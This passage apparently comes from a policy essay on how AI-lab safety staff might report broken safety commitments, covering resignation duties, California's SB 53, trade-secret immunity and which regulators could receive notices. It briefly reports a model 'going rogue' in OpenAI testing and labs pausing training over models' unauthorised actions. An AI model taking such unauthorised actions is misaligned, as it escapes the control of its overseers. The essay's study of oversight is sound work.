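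David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He had also led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This made him unusually well placed to compare the company's promises with its conduct. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*). His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The public already knew about that failure. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI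 replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

None of these statements, as reported, revealed an unpublished test result or showed that a company had broken its own framework. Coxon had apparently seen no such breach at Anthropic. The others may have had nothing like that to reveal, or may have felt bound to keep what they knew confidential.

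The clearest concession to someone who left was OpenAI's retreat over Daniel Kokotajlo's exit agreement. It concerned what former staff could say rather than how the company tested its models. Staff who stayed may have achieved more. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that, partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Those actions would have put pressure on the companies even without the letter.

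### What someone leaving may lawfully reveal

Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing an exit agreement and losing shares they had already earned. LawAI explains that the agreement would have barred them for life from criticising the company, even using publicly known facts. After the press reported this, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts. In July 2024, insiders also complained that its nondisclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October.

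OpenAI changed its contracts, but the general law that allowed the old ones has not changed, and companies can still enforce broad restrictions on former staff in many situations. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. Transformer reported that at a London event in November 2025, she made a show of sealing her lips whenever Facebook came up.

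Because SB 53 bans contracts that block protected disclosures, the evaluator could tell the Attorney General about the waived test no matter what she had signed. But the ban does not cover disclosures to the press, so it would not free her to describe the test in a magazine essay. It also mentions employees but not former employees, so she would be wise to send her report before she resigns. A law that required staff to report and resign should put the report first or expressly protect people who have left.

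Trade-secret law restricts a safety employee even if she has signed no contract. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that a company takes reasonable steps to protect. An employee who wrongly discloses one can face a lawsuit or prosecution. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the disclosure is "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

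The evaluator could use this immunity to give the Attorney General the test records, because a company that breaks its framework violates SB 53. The researcher who found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon could not rely on the immunity if her company had broken no law. SB 53 might protect her from dismissal and override her nondisclosure agreement, but it is less clear that SB 53 would defeat a federal trade-secret claim. Congress could protect her from such a claim by extending the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger.

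A noisy withdrawal partly avoids the problem because a notice without reasons need not contain any secrets. It also reduces the risk of spreading dangerous information. LawAI warns that an overly broad law could protect people who publish details of dangerous capabilities, helping criminals or foreign powers to reproduce them. If the researcher published her questions and the model's answers, she might cause the harm she was trying to prevent. She could instead name only the model and the commitment at issue in her notice, and save the evidence for a secure meeting. But such a notice would achieve little unless the official who received it had the power and expertise to investigate.

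### Who would receive the notice

The SEC could have followed up on a lawyer's notice because it can investigate any public company. The bodies that might receive a notice from safety staff have less experience with AI than the SEC has with public companies, and some have little power over developers.

| Recipient | What it could do with a notice | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Sue a developer for breaking SB 53, or refer a hotline call to another authority | No clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law |
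| California's Office of Emergency Services | Compare the notice with the company's incident reports and summaries of internal risk | No clear power to make a company change its behaviour |
| Illinois's Attorney General and emergency management agency | Compare the notice with incident reports from 2027 and audit reports from 2028; the Attorney General could sue | The duty to follow a framework does not begin until 2028 |
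| European AI Office | Compare the notice with the developer's safety report on the model, demand documents and test the model; the European Commission can restrict its sale and fine the developer | A model that the company uses only internally may fall outside the rules |
| A federal body | Depends on which body Congress chose and what powers it gave it | No federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks when the Institute for Law & AI reviewed SB 53 |

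The European AI Office could probably make the best use of a resignation notice. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must send the Office a report before they put a model on the European market, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. If a notice named one of the tests in that report, the Office would know which test to examine. It has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

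American staff would take a greater legal risk by telling the EU's AI Office than by telling their own state. California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the recipients it lists, which do not include foreign regulators. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to foreign ones. A researcher in San Francisco could send the Office a notice without supporting evidence at less risk, but she would need legal advice before handing over the evidence.

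An emergency agency could prepare for a disaster, but the Attorney General is better suited to investigating a notice about a skipped test, especially when the company has broken its framework. For dangers that break no law, LawAI favours a dedicated federal channel with experience of handling sensitive information. It suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, if that agency continued to collect developers' reports under Biden administration rules. Companies might worry less about trade secrets if their staff reported to a secure office. But Congress would also have to give that office the power to demand records and set deadlines for it to act on a notice. Otherwise, a researcher might resign and receive only an acknowledgement letter.

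### Losing the people most likely to object

A duty to resign would remove the employees who take safety most seriously. After the resignations of 2024, Kokotajlo said that departures had badly depleted OpenAI's researchers on the safety of human-level AI. Besides Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, Fortune (2024) named eight who had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment. The researchers who left did so voluntarily, and some would probably have gone whatever the law said, but a duty to resign would also force out people who wanted to stay and argue.

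A duty to resign would also help a manager who wanted to get rid of a critic. If he could persuade the directors to reject her report without a good answer, the law would force her out, and he could replace her with someone less likely to complain. Her successor would know less about the model, and everyone who had seen the same problem and said nothing would stay at the company.

Supporters of noisy withdrawal could reply, as the SEC did for lawyers, that the threat of resignation would make directors act, so few people would have to leave. A compulsory resignation would also be clearer than a voluntary one, because the Attorney General would know it meant the directors had failed to deal with a broken commitment. But a safety employee could report that failure in a notice and keep her job. Resigning adds pressure only if the company needs something from her that it cannot easily get from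 someone else, such as a signature.

The SEC's first proposal would have let in-house lawyers disown misleading documents while staying in their jobs. A similar rule for AI would require a researcher to notify the Attorney General within one working day if the directors refused to correct a safety report that she had helped prepare and reasonably believed was materially misleading. She would identify the part she no longer stood behind, stop working on that report, and carry on with her other work, so she could still test the next model.

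This would work well if the company published a report claiming that it had run every promised test. It would work less well for the evaluator in the example, because the company uses the model only internally and may not have produced any document about the missing test. She may also have had no part in writing the quarterly summary that the company sends to the state. Managers could also keep likely objectors away from such documents. A compulsory log of promised tests would reduce both problems if each entry had a named employee responsible for it, because that employee could disown a false entry.

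A safety employee who stayed at the lab would have to work beside people she had reported. They might not trust her, even if SB 53 protected her from retaliation. The law should let her resign if she would prefer to.

The other option is to make the company report the departure. SEC rules already require a public company to announce when its chief executive, chief financial officer or certain other senior officers leave. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about the resignation. A head of safety counts as one of the senior officers only if she is among the executives whose pay the company discloses, and the rules do not cover private developers.

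An AI law could require every large developer to name a few safety officers, such as its head of safety and the person responsible for its safety reports. If one of them left, the company would have to tell the Attorney General and the public within two business days, the same deadline the SEC proposed in 2003 for reporting a lawyer's departure. The company would have to state whether the officer had an unresolved disagreement about safety, and the officer could reply in a letter, as a departing auditor can. The public version could leave out trade secrets and dangerous details, but the Attorney General would receive the full account.

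The law should cover dismissals too. Under the SEC's 2003 proposal, a lawyer who reasonably believed that the company had fired her for reporting would have notified its chief legal officer, and the company would have had to disclose her notice. A similar rule for AI developers would discourage them from dismissing an officer to avoid reporting her resignation. It would also give the public more information than OpenAI provided when it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like. But he said that the kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled was essential to judging whether OpenAI's response was justified, according to 凤凰网.

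A filing would keep more objectors in their jobs than a duty to resign, because it would force no one to leave. But it would not cover an officer who stayed after losing an argument, or junior staff whose names were not on the list. Turnover could make the filings hard to interpret (Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI is "pretty much always leaving"), so readers would need the statement about disagreements to tell a protest from an ordinary change of job. The company could also pay a departing officer to say she had no disagreement, so the law would have to forbid such payments and let her correct the filing even if she had signed an agreement not to criticise the company.
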